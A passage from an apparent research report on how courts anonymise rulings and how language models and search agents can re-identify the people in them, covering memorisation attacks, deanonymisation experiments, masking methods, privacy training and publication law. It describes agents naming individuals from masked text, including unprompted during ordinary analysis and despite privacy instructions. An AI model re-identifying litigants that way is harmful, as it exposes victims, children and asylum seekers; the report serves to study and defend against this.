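The material the program could look up mattered far more than whether the model could reason. With the general library, the program recovered quasi-identifiers more than twice as often as direct identifiers, probably because the rest of a judgment often contains clues to a missing year or place but seldom to a surname.

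The percentages count masked details, not people, and only exact matches count as correct, so "John Smith" is wrong if the original has "Mr John Smith". It is unclear how closely the general library resembles the real web. The artificial articles summarised the original judgments, so the 7% figure may be too high for cases that nobody wrote about. On the other hand, the model was small and could search only the library, which may make the figure too low.

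The 82% figure comes from what the researchers call a worst case, but unmasked copies of rulings exist. A party to one of the German rulings had posted the original online. A court might also mask a ruling only after others have copied it into a corpus.

### Memorised names

A model trained on unmasked rulings may be able to identify people without a library. Lukas and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on human rights cases, e-mails and reviews of healthcare facilities, then trying to extract personal details from the models. In one attack, they had the model generate text and collected the names that appeared in it. In another, they blanked out a name in a sentence and searched for the most likely replacement, with or without a list of candidates.

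The models leaked personal details from their training text. Removing names with software beforehand reduced the leakage but did not end it, since the software misses some names. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. When each sentence counted as a record, the models still leaked about 3% of the personal details. Treating sentences as separate records is a particular weakness for rulings, because a ruling may repeat a party's name in dozens of sentences.

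Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that experiments like this one overstate memorisation. A model that reads "Jane Smith" and produces "jane.smith@" followed by a common domain may be guessing. To separate guesses from memory, they measured how much of the target *s* was already visible in the prompt *p*:

$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest string that } s \text{ and } p \text{ share}}{\text{length of } s}$$

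Luo and colleagues tested three models in 32 languages on e-mail addresses and phone numbers from the models' own training data. Given the text that came just before each address, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the e-mail addresses. On average, about 90% of a reproduced address already appeared in the prompt, compared with 50% for addresses the model did not reproduce. When they counted only prompts that contained less than half of the address, the success rate fell almost to zero.

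This is a good reason to check for hints before attributing a result to memorisation, but the finding may not hold for rulings. A litigant's surname doesn't follow from the facts of the case the way an e-mail address follows from a name. Luo and colleagues also tested older models after general pretraining, while Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a specific set of documents, as developers of legal models do.

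Newer and larger models can recognise at least some people from a description. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on real people who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews. Three recent models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) correctly named between 15% and 28% of the people without searching the web. The models had probably seen some of these web pages in training.

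Pretraining on millions of American opinions that name the parties might have the same effect for litigants. Researchers could test this with Stammbach and Henderson's two versions of ModernBERT by masking the parties' names in opinions from the corpus and checking whether the version trained on those opinions recovers more names than the original. They should use opinions about obscure people, since either version may have learned famous people's names from other text.

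### Search agents

Nobody seems to have published a large test of search agents on anonymised rulings. The closest evidence is a case from May 2026. The Committee on Judicial Conduct and Disability (2026), which reviews misconduct findings against US federal judges, upheld a sanction in an order that refers to the judge only as the "subject judge". A journalist gave the published documents to two AI research tools, and both gave the same name in about ten minutes, according to Above the Law's *Judiciary Tried To Hide ‘Sex In Chambers’ Judge’s Name* (2026). A source familiar with the investigation then confirmed the name to Bloomberg Law.

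The tools used details in the documents to rule out candidates, much as one would with the nurse. The documents used the term "District Attorney", which ruled out judges in Florida, where local prosecutors have a different title. Investigators had interviewed clerks who had worked for the judge as early as 2020, which ruled out judges appointed after that year. A few more such details left one person.

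The judges who anonymised the documents had gone as far as avoiding pronouns, so the case is a warning about how hard anonymisation is. But we can't infer from it how often agents succeed, because the pool of candidates was small from the start and a federal judge leaves a long public record. The journalist had also worked out the name without confirmation from a source, and a failed attempt would probably not have made the news.

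Larger experiments used other kinds of text. In Wen and Li's test, the five best agent configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews when they could search the web. If the person appeared in the search results, the agent usually identified them. Of the names suggested by the six strongest configurations, 18% to 45% were correct overall, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high-confidence.

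Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. All had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, but the researchers removed those links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each profile cost $1 to $4, less than Deuber and colleagues paid a student for one ruling, and the agent's work is far quicker to repeat thousands of times.

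An agent may also identify someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents received an anonymised source and a second source with overlapping details. Even when asked for ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 linked the right individual in 16 of 20 cases. A lawyer who asks an agent for background on an anonymised ruling could therefore receive an answer that names someone.

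Telling a model to protect privacy only partly helps. In Wen and Li's test, such an instruction cut the model's accuracy at identifying people from 75.1% to 21.6% on the transcripts they used. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, so the name could still appear in the search records.

How well these results apply to rulings depends mainly on what is on the public web about the person. Wen and Li's subjects all had web pages, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their forum users were easier to identify than most. The rate was lower for real interviews, where Wen and Li could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%) of the 1,250 anonymised interviews Anthropic had published about how people use AI at work. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection, but these scientists had described their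 past research, which scientists publish under their own names.

Many litigants are more like the average interviewee than the scientists. A tenant in a dispute over a deposit, for example, may have left no public trace of it. A surgeon sued over an operation, or a nurse whose arrest made the local paper, is much easier to find. Unlike the interviews, rulings also give exact dates, sums of money and injuries, and an appeal produces a second ruling on the same events. However, court staff remove details specifically to prevent identification, and they may do it more carefully than the researchers did.

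A larger share of the answers would also be wrong when most people can't be found. Suppose an agent goes through 1,000 rulings and correctly names 34 people, the same share as in the real interviews. Lermen and colleagues' agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the forum users. At that rate, it would wrongly name about 71 of the other 966 people, so about two thirds of its names would be wrong. Keeping only the high-confidence answers should reduce this share, but a careless user might not do this.

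### Who is harmed

Rulings often describe private matters, such as an illness, a debt or an affair. Once someone attaches a name to a ruling, the text reveals all of this about that person. Ko and colleagues make the same point about search histories. Nyffenegger and colleagues mention unfair treatment by insurers, extortion and public defamation as possible results.

Identification often puts someone at risk other than the person whose conduct the court was judging. A ruling on a sexual offence may describe the assault in detail, and many victims know their attacker, so identifying the attacker can also identify the victim. A custody ruling may discuss a child's behaviour and the parents' failings. The child had no say in the case and may have to live with the record for decades. Identifying the nurse would also help identify the colleague who testified that she saw him at the drug cabinet.

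Being identified can put asylum seekers in physical danger. A ruling on an asylum claim may set out the political activity or sexual orientation that puts the person at risk in their home country. The authorities there could use this information against the person after a deportation, or against relatives who stayed behind. They may have police files and travel records to compare with the ruling. The experiments above used only public sources or documents that the researchers supplied, so they don't measure what a hostile government could do with its own records.

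Many legal systems treat a conviction as spent after some years, so the person no longer has to disclose it for most purposes, but re-identification could still reveal it. If the nurse applies for a job ten years after his release, an employer's agent might connect him to the ruling. Over about a decade, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after convicts had been re-identified. Nyffenegger and colleagues attribute these re-identifications to careless media coverage. The harm therefore doesn't require AI, but AI could make it more common.

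A false match can be just as damaging. The table at the start of this section is based on the assumption that the nurse lives in the town where he works. If he commutes from elsewhere, a reader who follows the table will wrongly identify the one male nurse in his thirties who does live there. That man may never learn why employers keep turning him down.

### When names are already public

In countries such as the United States and Canada, these precautions may seem pointless because courts usually publish the parties' names, including in the titles of rulings. Courts also have good reason to do so, since the public can't easily check whether they treat people equally if it doesn't know who those people are.

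But courts that name most people still make exceptions, for children for example, and the misconduct order shows that an American court document can be as vulnerable as a Swiss one. Even when a name is public, it may be hard to find in an old court file. Lermen and colleagues call this kind of protection practical obscurity and argue that it no longer holds for pseudonymous internet users. They add that language models mostly exploit clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but at a much lower cost. Similarly, anyone who types in a name can have an agent find and summarise a ruling that names the person, even if nobody has read it for twenty years.

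If a court decides to hide a party's name after publishing a ruling, it can replace the copy on its own website, but it cannot remove the name from copies already in training corpora or from any model that has memorised it.

Fear of re-identification can lead courts to publish fewer rulings. Only 2.3% of German court decisions appeared on free official websites over about a decade, according to Deuber and colleagues. Nyffenegger and colleagues suspect that worries about poor anonymisation partly explain why German courts publish so little. A model trained on the few published rulings will learn even less about ordinary disputes, and the public will find it harder to notice when courts treat people unfairly.

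## Removing identities from rulings

To protect people's privacy, a court can remove identifying details from a ruling before publishing it. But many of those details matter legally, so removing them can make the ruling less useful to a reader or a model.

### Six ways to mask a sentence

Suppose the nurse's original ruling contains the sentence "On 12 March 2024, Daniel Moser, 34, a nurse at Altwil Hospital, took 40 ampoules of morphine." The court could publish it in any of these forms:

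| Method | Published sentence |
|---|---|
| Redaction | On ████, ████, ██, a ████ at ████, took 40 ampoules of morphine. |
| Initials | On 12 March 2024, D. M., 34, a nurse at A. Hospital, took 40 ampoules of morphine. |
| Placeholders | On DATE 1, PERSON 1, AGE 1, a nurse at HOSPITAL 1, took 40 ampoules of morphine. |
| Realistic substitutes | On 2 April 2024, Peter Frei, 36, a nurse at Neudorf Hospital, took 40 ampoules of morphine. |
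| Generalisation | In early 2024, a hospital employee in his thirties took dozens of ampoules of an opioid. |
| Full rewriting | A man abused his access to his employer's medicines to steal a large quantity of a controlled drug. |

Redaction protects the nurse well, but it also hides his job, which the court might count against him at sentencing. Identical blanks make it hard to tell people apart. If a later sentence reads "████ saw ████ at the drug cabinet", the reader has to guess who the witness was. Evert (2025), in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text*, ranks redaction as the method that loses the most information.

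Initials let readers tell people apart, but anyone with a hospital's staff list can search it for a nurse with the initials D. M. In Deuber and colleagues' experiment, the German rulings used initials and complete omissions about equally often, but almost four times as many of the confirmed identifications involved initials. Some German courts were still dismissing complaints about initials on the grounds that they protect people well enough, although random letters are much safer.

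Placeholders also hide the letters, and they show who did what. But a reader can't tell from DATE 1 how long the prosecution waited to bring charges, or which version of the theft statute applied. Masking places causes a similar problem. *Thunder-DeID* (Hahm, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that a court needs the address of a crime to confirm that it has jurisdiction, but South Korean courts must mask the district and street before publication.

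Replacing names and dates with realistic substitutes keeps the text natural, which suits model training. Software can move every date in a ruling by the same number of days, so the intervals between events stay correct. If it misses a real name, a reader may not notice, because the substitutes look just as real. However, an invented name for a nurse, such as Peter Frei, may belong to an actual nurse, and a shifted date can put a theft on the wrong side of a change in the law.

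Generalisation replaces details with vaguer terms that are still true. But "dozens of ampoules" doesn't show which penalty applies if the law sets a higher one from 50 ampoules upwards. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) prefer generalisation to deletion in principle, but note that many combinations of vaguer terms could protect a person, and that finding the one that preserves the most information is difficult.

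In full rewriting, a language model rephrases the whole text. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is told what to protect and what to preserve, and improves its own instructions by trial and error. Rewriting can remove identifying details that no list of names would include. But the result is no longer the court's text. For example, the rewritten sentence in the table says the nurse "abused his access", a legal judgement that the original doesn't contain.

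### How an automated system works

An automated system starts with labelled examples. People read rulings and mark every passage that could identify someone, often with a category and a level of risk. For AnGer, a research project at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg in Germany, at least five people marked each ruling, and a further step resolved their disagreements. This repeated marking matters because, as Doan Dang and Werner (2026) point out in *Wie robust ist die vollautomatische Anonymisierung von Gerichtsentscheidungen?*, a test can't establish a recall above 99% if the reference labels are only 97% correct.

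A language model then learns to detect such passages. It labels each token as the beginning of an identifying passage, its continuation, or neither. In "Daniel Moser took", "Daniel" begins a passage, "Moser" continues it, and "took" is neither. The AnGer model has 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so a court can run it on its own computers instead of sending unmasked rulings to an outside company.

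The model has to use context, because the same word can be harmless in one place and identifying in another. "Zurich" usually stays in a Swiss ruling when it means the city, but not when it is part of an insurance company's name. Korean courts normally leave the names of public institutions visible, but in one case they masked the name of a prison because the defendant and the victim both worked there.

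Next, the software replaces the passages it has found. It should use the same replacement for a person throughout, or the nurse may become PERSON 1 in the facts and PERSON 4 in the reasons. To catch missed mentions, the software can search the whole ruling for any term the model detected at least once. This raises recall (the share of identifying passages that the system masks) but lowers precision (the share of masked passages that needed masking), because it also replaces harmless uses of the same word.

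Finally, a person may review the result. At the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, court staff see the suggested replacements beside the masked ruling and can add any the software missed.

Evert, who co-leads AnGer, thinks such reviews offer less protection than they seem to. In the heise online interview *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, Evert argues that people trust a good system and stop looking for its rare mistakes. In one ruling, the system missed every mention of a witness called Wiese, which is also the German word for "meadow". A tired reviewer could easily miss them too.

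Evert's team found names that people had overlooked, both in its own material and in published rulings. Human reviewers make mistakes, but their review may still be useful. A better test would give reviewers the same rulings with and without the software's suggestions and count the names that remain. The time review takes is a stronger argument for full automation. German courts decide about 1.5 million cases a year, and even ten minutes of review for each would take 250,000 hours.

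### Swiss, German and Korean systems

In *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023) trained the Swiss court's detector on rulings that court staff had already masked by hand. They had 119,156 rulings in German, French and Italian, and used 80% of the data for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 10% for testing. A general multilingual model had a recall of 83.76%, and one with extra pretraining on Swiss legal text reached 92.57%. Nyffenegger and colleagues describe this as raising the recall of the court's system from 83% to 93%.

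The improvement disappears when the software also replaces every occurrence of each detected term in the ruling, as the court's system does. The general model then reaches 94.95% and the Swiss legal model 94.85%, and the general model is also more precise. The test also treats the staff's own masking as correct, so a system loses no points for missing a name that the staff missed.

In Germany, AnGer built on a project for Bavaria's justice ministry that had focused on tenancy and traffic cases in local courts. The collection for these cases has 570 rulings, a quarter of them reserved for testing. Doan Dang and Werner report a recall for direct identifiers of 98.90% in tenancy cases and 99.34% in traffic cases.

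The same model's recall fell to 95.25% on rulings from higher regional courts. In intellectual property cases it was only 83.38%, partly because song titles and authors' names are hard to classify. The team then trained the model further on rulings from these courts. According to FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, the project's final report, recall rose above 99% in ten of eleven areas of law, on a collection of 1,477 rulings. Doan Dang and Werner report lower recall on a smaller version of the collection, with 98.11% overall and only two areas above 99%.

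The results also vary by type of detail:

| Detail in higher-court rulings | Recall |
|---|---|
| Names of people | 99.15% |
| Addresses | 98.21% |
| Company names | 92.20% |
| Dates | 83.84% |
| Quasi-identifiers, such as a job | 53.00% |

These figures count a passage only if the model also put it in the right category, so the model may have masked more than they suggest. Still, the system is close to solving the problem only for names, and only in the kinds of case it was trained on. It is much less reliable for the job, age and circumstances that could identify the nurse, so Doan Dang and Werner go too far in calling automatic anonymisation of German rulings a solved problem. The final report acknowledges that rulings from higher courts often need such details masked, though it says the model does this.

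German courts are already using AI to remove identities from rulings. Bavaria began a project in May 2026 to mask and publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years with a tool called ALeKS, according to Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association. JANO, which Hesse and Baden-Württemberg are developing, still needs people to work on each ruling.

South Korea's courts have had less success. Their automatic masking tool was reportedly only 8% to 15% accurate between 2019 and 2025. Hahm and colleagues built Thunder-DeID as a possible replacement, but they had no access to unmasked rulings, so they used 4,500 published judgments on violence, indecent assault and fraud. Annotators labelled 27,402 masked details by the kind of information hidden, choosing from 595 labels. Software then filled the gaps with invented names and addresses, or with real place and business names from public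 lists, and changed them in every round of training.

The largest model reached an F1 of 0.991 for deciding which tokens to mask, and 0.897 for also choosing the right label. It was tested on 900 judgments that had gone through the same refilling process. Real rulings may contain nicknames, misspellings and identifying remarks that never appear in the lists, so the model could do worse on them. Its scores are also only roughly comparable with the figure for the courts' current tool, which was calculated with a different measure and on different texts.

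### From 99% recall to leaked names

A recall of 99% sounds nearly perfect, but a ruling may mention names and addresses dozens of times, and one missed mention can be enough to identify someone. If a ruling has *n* identifying mentions, the system finds each with probability *r*, and misses are independent of one another, the probability that at least one remains is

$$P(\text{leak}) = 1 - r^n$$

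If recall is 99% and misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one of 50 identifying mentions in a ruling is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. The chance is lower for the higher-court rulings in AnGer's collection, which average about 18 high-risk passages each.

| Identifying mentions | 95% recall | 99% recall | 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 4.9% |

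Misses aren't independent, as the witness called Wiese shows. Suppose the 50 mentions are five names appearing ten times each, and the system finds either every mention of a name or none. At 99% recall, the share of rulings with a leak drops from 39% to 4.9%. The remaining leaks are more serious, because the name is visible all ten times.

Some apparent misses are also harmless. Doan Dang and Werner examined 117 rulings in which the model seemed to miss exactly one direct identifier. In 28, it had split one passage into two, in 24 the reference labels were wrong, and only 19 were real misses. The table therefore probably overstates how often a good system leaks a name, but even a 1% leak rate would affect 500 of Bavaria's 50,000 decisions.

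Manual masking also misses names. AnGer's final report concludes that its system does at least as well as current manual practice in the areas of law it was trained on. The system's developers made this comparison themselves, but manual practice is the right standard. Before a court rejects software for missing one name in a hundred, it should check how many names its staff miss.

### Recall and resistance to attack

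Recall measures the share of identifying details labelled by people in the test rulings that a system removes. A system with high recall can still offer little protection, because an attacker only needs enough remaining information to identify one person.

The Text Anonymization Benchmark, which addresses part of this problem, consists of 1,268 European Court of Human Rights rulings in which law students marked what to mask. Pilán and colleagues count an identifier as protected only if the system masks every mention of it. If a ruling names the nurse four times and the software masks three, ordinary recall is 75%, but his name counts as unprotected. The benchmark also scores direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers separately.

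| System | Ordinary recall | Direct identifiers protected | Quasi-identifiers protected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a Microsoft privacy tool | 71% | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| General-purpose name detector | 91% | 94% | 87% | 44% |
| Model trained on the benchmark's rulings | 92% | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio had ordinary recall overall but missed every case number, a serious failure because anyone can use one to look up the applicant. The general-purpose detector caught the case numbers only because it masks most long numbers, and more than half of what it masked didn't need masking. Training on similar rulings worked much better, partly because Pilán and colleagues penalized the model ten times as much for missing a word as for masking one unnecessarily.

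Even this benchmark depends on human judgement about what might help an attacker. The annotators masked about 68% of the details they considered, but some were noticeably stricter than others. The scores also give every quasi-identifier equal weight. Suppose the nurse's ruling gives his town, job, sex and age. A system that masks his sex and age leaves 40 people who fit (the town's nurses), while one that masks his job and age leaves about 3,000 (the town's men). Both systems have the same recall because each masked two of the four details.

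In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead measure the risk of re-identification. They drew 100 profiles from US census data and had a language model write texts about these people, such as a conversation with a doctor. Each text contained one direct identifier, such as an address, and five indirect ones, such as a birth date or occupation. After a privacy tool masked the text, GPT-4.1 tried to guess the hidden details.

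If GPT-4.1 got the direct identifier right, the researchers counted the person as re-identified. Otherwise, they used census statistics to estimate the chance that the correct guesses would pick out the right person from the whole US population. They counted a chance above one in five as a successful attack.

Across 12 tools, the attack succeeded on an average of 44% of the texts that stated the details plainly, and on 69% when the details were in an unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting. When the text only hinted at the indirect details, the tools lowered the success rate only slightly, from 32% to 28%. Microsoft's Azure tool did best on the plain texts, where the attack succeeded on 22%, but it often masked harmless words too. GPT-4.1 with a short masking instruction came close, at 26%, and left more of the text intact.

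In the plain texts, most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers. One system masks a text repeatedly, using a language model's guesses to find what still needs hiding. It cut the attacker's success rate to 2% when it was given the exact kinds of detail the attacker wanted, but the rate was 44% when it was given a random five of the 15 kinds. A court is usually in the second situation, because it doesn't know what an attacker already knows.

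RAT-Bench contains no rulings, and its re-identification rates are high partly by design, since the researchers selected people whose details made them easy to single out. None of the tools was trained specifically on rulings. But the attacker couldn't search the web, unlike the agents described in the previous section. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many litigants an attacker could identify, but it is a good reason to test courts' anonymization systems against an attacker as well as against labels.

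Evert's team ran a small test in which six people tried to identify the individuals in ten masked local-court rulings. None succeeded, but one worked out the city from a reference to its rent index, which a detector that looks only for names would miss.

### Filtering the training data

Developers who train models on rulings can add privacy protections beyond those the courts apply, but they often haven't. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues reviewed five major training efforts, including GPT-3, and found that none had filtered out private information.

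For Pile of Law, Henderson and colleagues compared how courts in different countries decide what to hide. The rules vary, but nearly all the legal systems they compared protect the identities of children, and none normally allows publication of birth dates, financial account numbers or identity numbers. They recommend removing these from any training set, even if they are already public elsewhere, and suggest that developers treat American court rules, which favour openness, as a minimum. Pile of Law itself relies on the filtering each source had already applied, and Henderson and colleagues warn that some sensitive material may have slipped through.

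Other decisions depend on the case. American courts often let people who report a sexual assault use a pseudonym, but publish the names of most adult defendants. A training set that followed this approach would keep the nurse's name but might remove an asylum seeker's.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether a model could learn such distinctions from decisions of the US immigration appeals board, which names some applicants and gives only initials for others. The model predicted the board's choice with an F1 of about 80%. It became more likely to recommend hiding the name in an unrelated biography when the researchers added a sentence about asylum or torture, and less likely when they added one about a crime. Such a model could help developers filter large collections, but it would also learn any inconsistency in how the board protects applicants' identities.

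Privacy rules from another field can remove too much from rulings. A tool for medical privacy flagged dates in 99% of the decisions from two American benefits boards, and the names of medical facilities in nearly all of them. One board named a doctor in about 26% of its decisions, the other in 0.36%. Henderson and colleagues connect this difference to fraud by doctors, which is more common in the first board's field and gives the public a reason to know the doctors' names.

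Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, since models memorise repeated passages more readily. Deduplication would help if the nurse's ruling appeared in three databases, but not if an appeal court retold the facts in its own words. Krčo and colleagues note that models can memorise information across quite different passages. Removing every repeated passage could also damage a legal corpus, because courts have good reason to quote the same statutes and precedents.

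### Privacy during training

Differential privacy, the noise-adding method mentioned earlier, sets a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record. In its simplest form, it requires that

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

where *M* is the training procedure, *D* and *D′* are two training sets that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of models that training might produce. If ε is 0.1, adding the nurse's ruling can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If ε is 5, it can multiply that probability by 148, which is a very weak guarantee. To achieve this kind of limit, the training program caps each record's effect on the parameters before it adds the noise.

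It is hard to decide what counts as a record in a set of rulings. If each ruling is one record and the nurse appears in both a trial ruling and an appeal, his protection weakens from *e*<sup>ε</sup> to *e*<sup>2ε</sup>. Loiseau and colleagues say that researchers haven't agreed on how to define records for ordinary text. Krčo and colleagues say that the noise also makes models less useful, often considerably.

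In federated learning, each court trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends only the parameter changes to a central server, so no one has to collect all the rulings in one place. The finished model can still memorise a name, so this approach also needs masking or differential privacy.

### The cost to legal performance

There is little evidence on how masking affects a model's performance on legal tasks. In the most direct comparison, Chalkidis and colleagues' work on Strasbourg cases described earlier, most models predicted violations about as well from masked text, and the strongest lost about two points. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* mentions a Swedish medical model that performed as well or nearly as well after training on text with substitute names. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to law, because a legal result can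 depend on a date or place, while a diagnosis seldom depends on a patient's name or address.

Loiseau and colleagues test on human rights rulings, among other texts, but they measure what survives masking by how similar the masked document is in meaning to the original. This could miss the loss of a decisive fact. Changing the nurse's age from 34 to "an adult" doesn't affect how the law on theft applies. But if the court changes another defendant's age from 17 to "a young person", a model may be unable to determine whether juvenile law applies, even though the two versions of the ruling are almost identical.

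A better experiment would train six copies of one model on the same rulings, using a different one of the six masking methods for each copy, and test them on cases that depend on an age, a date or a quantity. It should also test for bias. The Indian bail model learned to treat Hindu and Muslim names differently, and random substitute names might prevent that.

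## Rules on publishing and reusing rulings

Whether a court must hide a convicted defendant's name, and what a developer may do with the ruling afterwards, depends on the jurisdiction. Permission to publish a ruling does not necessarily include permission to name the defendant, copy the ruling in bulk along with thousands of others, or train a model on the copies, though people often assume it does. In England, for example, judgments are public, usually name the parties and are free to republish, but a company needs a licence to analyse them in bulk.

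| Legal system | Publication | Names of the parties | Bulk copying and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal courts) | written opinions go online | usually given | no copyright in opinions |
| Switzerland (top court) | rulings go online | normally removed | no copyright in rulings, but privacy law applies |
| France | free online by law | removed | allowed, except to profile judges |
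| England and Wales | mostly higher courts, on an official site | usually given | copying is free, bulk analysis needs a licence |
| China | the default on paper, less common in practice | given or shortened, depending on the case | no copyright in rulings, but privacy law applies |

### Whether courts publish

In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal courts to post their written opinions online in searchable form. A judge can seal a document to keep it from the public, but needs a good reason because American law presumes that court records are open. In France, Article L. 111-13 of the Code of Judicial Organisation gives the public free electronic access to the rulings of the ordinary courts, which have been putting them online in stages.

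In China, the Supreme People's Court's 2016 provisions also make publication the default, with exceptions such as state secrets, juvenile crime and divorce, plus anything else a court considers unsuitable. The number of criminal verdicts online fell steeply after 2018 even though those provisions hadn't changed, so a developer can't tell from the official rules what a Chinese corpus leaves out. Since 2024, Chinese courts have had an internal database that only court staff can search, so a model commissioned by the courts could learn from a fuller record than an outsider's model.

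### Whether rulings name people

An American court would name the nurse. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require a complaint to name all the parties, and the redaction rules cover only a few details. People who file documents in federal court must shorten birth dates to the year, children's names to initials, and Social Security and account numbers to the last four digits. In criminal cases, they must also shorten home addresses to the city and state. Court clerks don't have to check that filers have done this.

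Under Article 27 of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court Act, the court generally publishes its rulings in anonymised form. The article doesn't list the details to remove, so court staff have to judge whether a person's town or job would reveal their identity.

Under the more specific French article, courts always remove the names of parties and other private individuals. They remove further identifying details only if disclosure would threaten someone's safety or privacy. Judges' names normally stay, but since 2019 the article has made it a crime to reuse them to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how judges work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban in 2019, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them or to litigants choosing which court hears their case.

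A French developer may train a model to predict what a court will do, but not what a particular judge will do. The ban applies whether predicting a judge's decisions is the aim of the reuse or only its effect. A model trained on rulings that name the judge might learn individual judges' habits even if the developer didn't intend it, so deleting judges' names before training is probably safest.

### Licences for bulk use

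England and Wales have the most explicit rules on bulk use. The Open Justice Licence on Find Case Law, the official site, lets anyone copy the judgments, publish them and build them into a commercial product, according to The National Archives' *What you can do freely*. The licence doesn't cover computational analysis, which The National Archives' *When you need permission* defines as including any bulk search by software to identify, extract or enrich the records' contents. Training a model on the whole collection almost certainly counts as computational analysis, since it involves automatically processing many judgments.

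According to The National Archives' *How to get permission*, a developer who wants permission must answer 29 questions in one session, and the application then goes to a licence team and a "Discovery Board". In July 2026, the courts' administrative service, HMCTS, adopted a similar system that requires a licence for computational analysis of data from its Court and Tribunal Hearings Service (HMCTS, 2026).

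The line between free and licensed use is odd. A publisher can put the judgments on its own site without a licence, but a student has to apply for one to use software to count how often appeals succeed across the collection.

The British government can attach conditions to the reuse of English judgments because it generally treats them as Crown copyright. American federal law gives no copyright in the work of federal officials, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020) that judges cannot own the opinions they write. Germany's Copyright Act also excludes court decisions from protection, and any headnotes the court itself writes. Neither country could restrict training by claiming copyright in the rulings.

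A website that hosts rulings can still set terms of use. The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a non-profit that publishes Canadian rulings, sued the legal AI company Caseway in November 2024 for breaching its terms and infringing its copyright, according to Goodmans' *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* (2026). Caseway's defence was that it had never accessed CanLII's content and had used other public sources, according to the blog Creative First. It didn't argue that it was entitled to take the content.

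*CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026) reports that the two sides settled in March 2026 on confidential terms. The settlement leaves open how far a host can control rulings it didn't write.

### Publishers' summaries and the ROSS case

A court did decide a related dispute over a publisher's headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit describes how the startup ROSS built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. ROSS already had about ten million opinions, which were free of copyright, but it lacked examples of which passages answer which questions.

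A contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS to train its system on. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". To save effort, the writers based thousands of the questions on headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. The "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote, so ROSS trained its system partly on the judgement of Westlaw's editors.

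In a batch of 2,830 headnotes, the trial judge found 2,243 for which the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the judicial opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit agreed that the headnotes were protected and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission.

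The court held that editors make enough choices about what to include in the headnotes and how to phrase them for copyright to protect the headnotes. It rejected ROSS's fair use defense, even though ROSS never showed the headnotes to its users. The court called ROSS's purpose "minimally transformative at best" because ROSS was building a direct competitor to Westlaw, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

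The critics' main objection is that the court misapplied the merger doctrine (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). Under this doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways, because protecting the words would amount to protecting the idea. The doctrine may well apply to summaries of legal rules, since a summary that strays far from the court's wording may misstate the rule. Under Westlaw's guidelines, editors should generally follow the court's language and keep headnotes under 800 characters where possible.

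The trial judge's method partly answers this objection. He counted only headnotes that the memo questions followed much more closely than they followed the opinion, which suggests that the point could be put in more than one way. But two or three ways may still be too few, and a publisher that owns thousands of short statements of law has some control over how others can describe the law.

The economic argument against ROSS is stronger. According to Above the Law, the trial court found that ROSS could have created everything it took, or paid LegalEase to create it, without using Westlaw's material. Copying saved ROSS the cost of its own editors, and ROSS then sold the result to Westlaw's customers.

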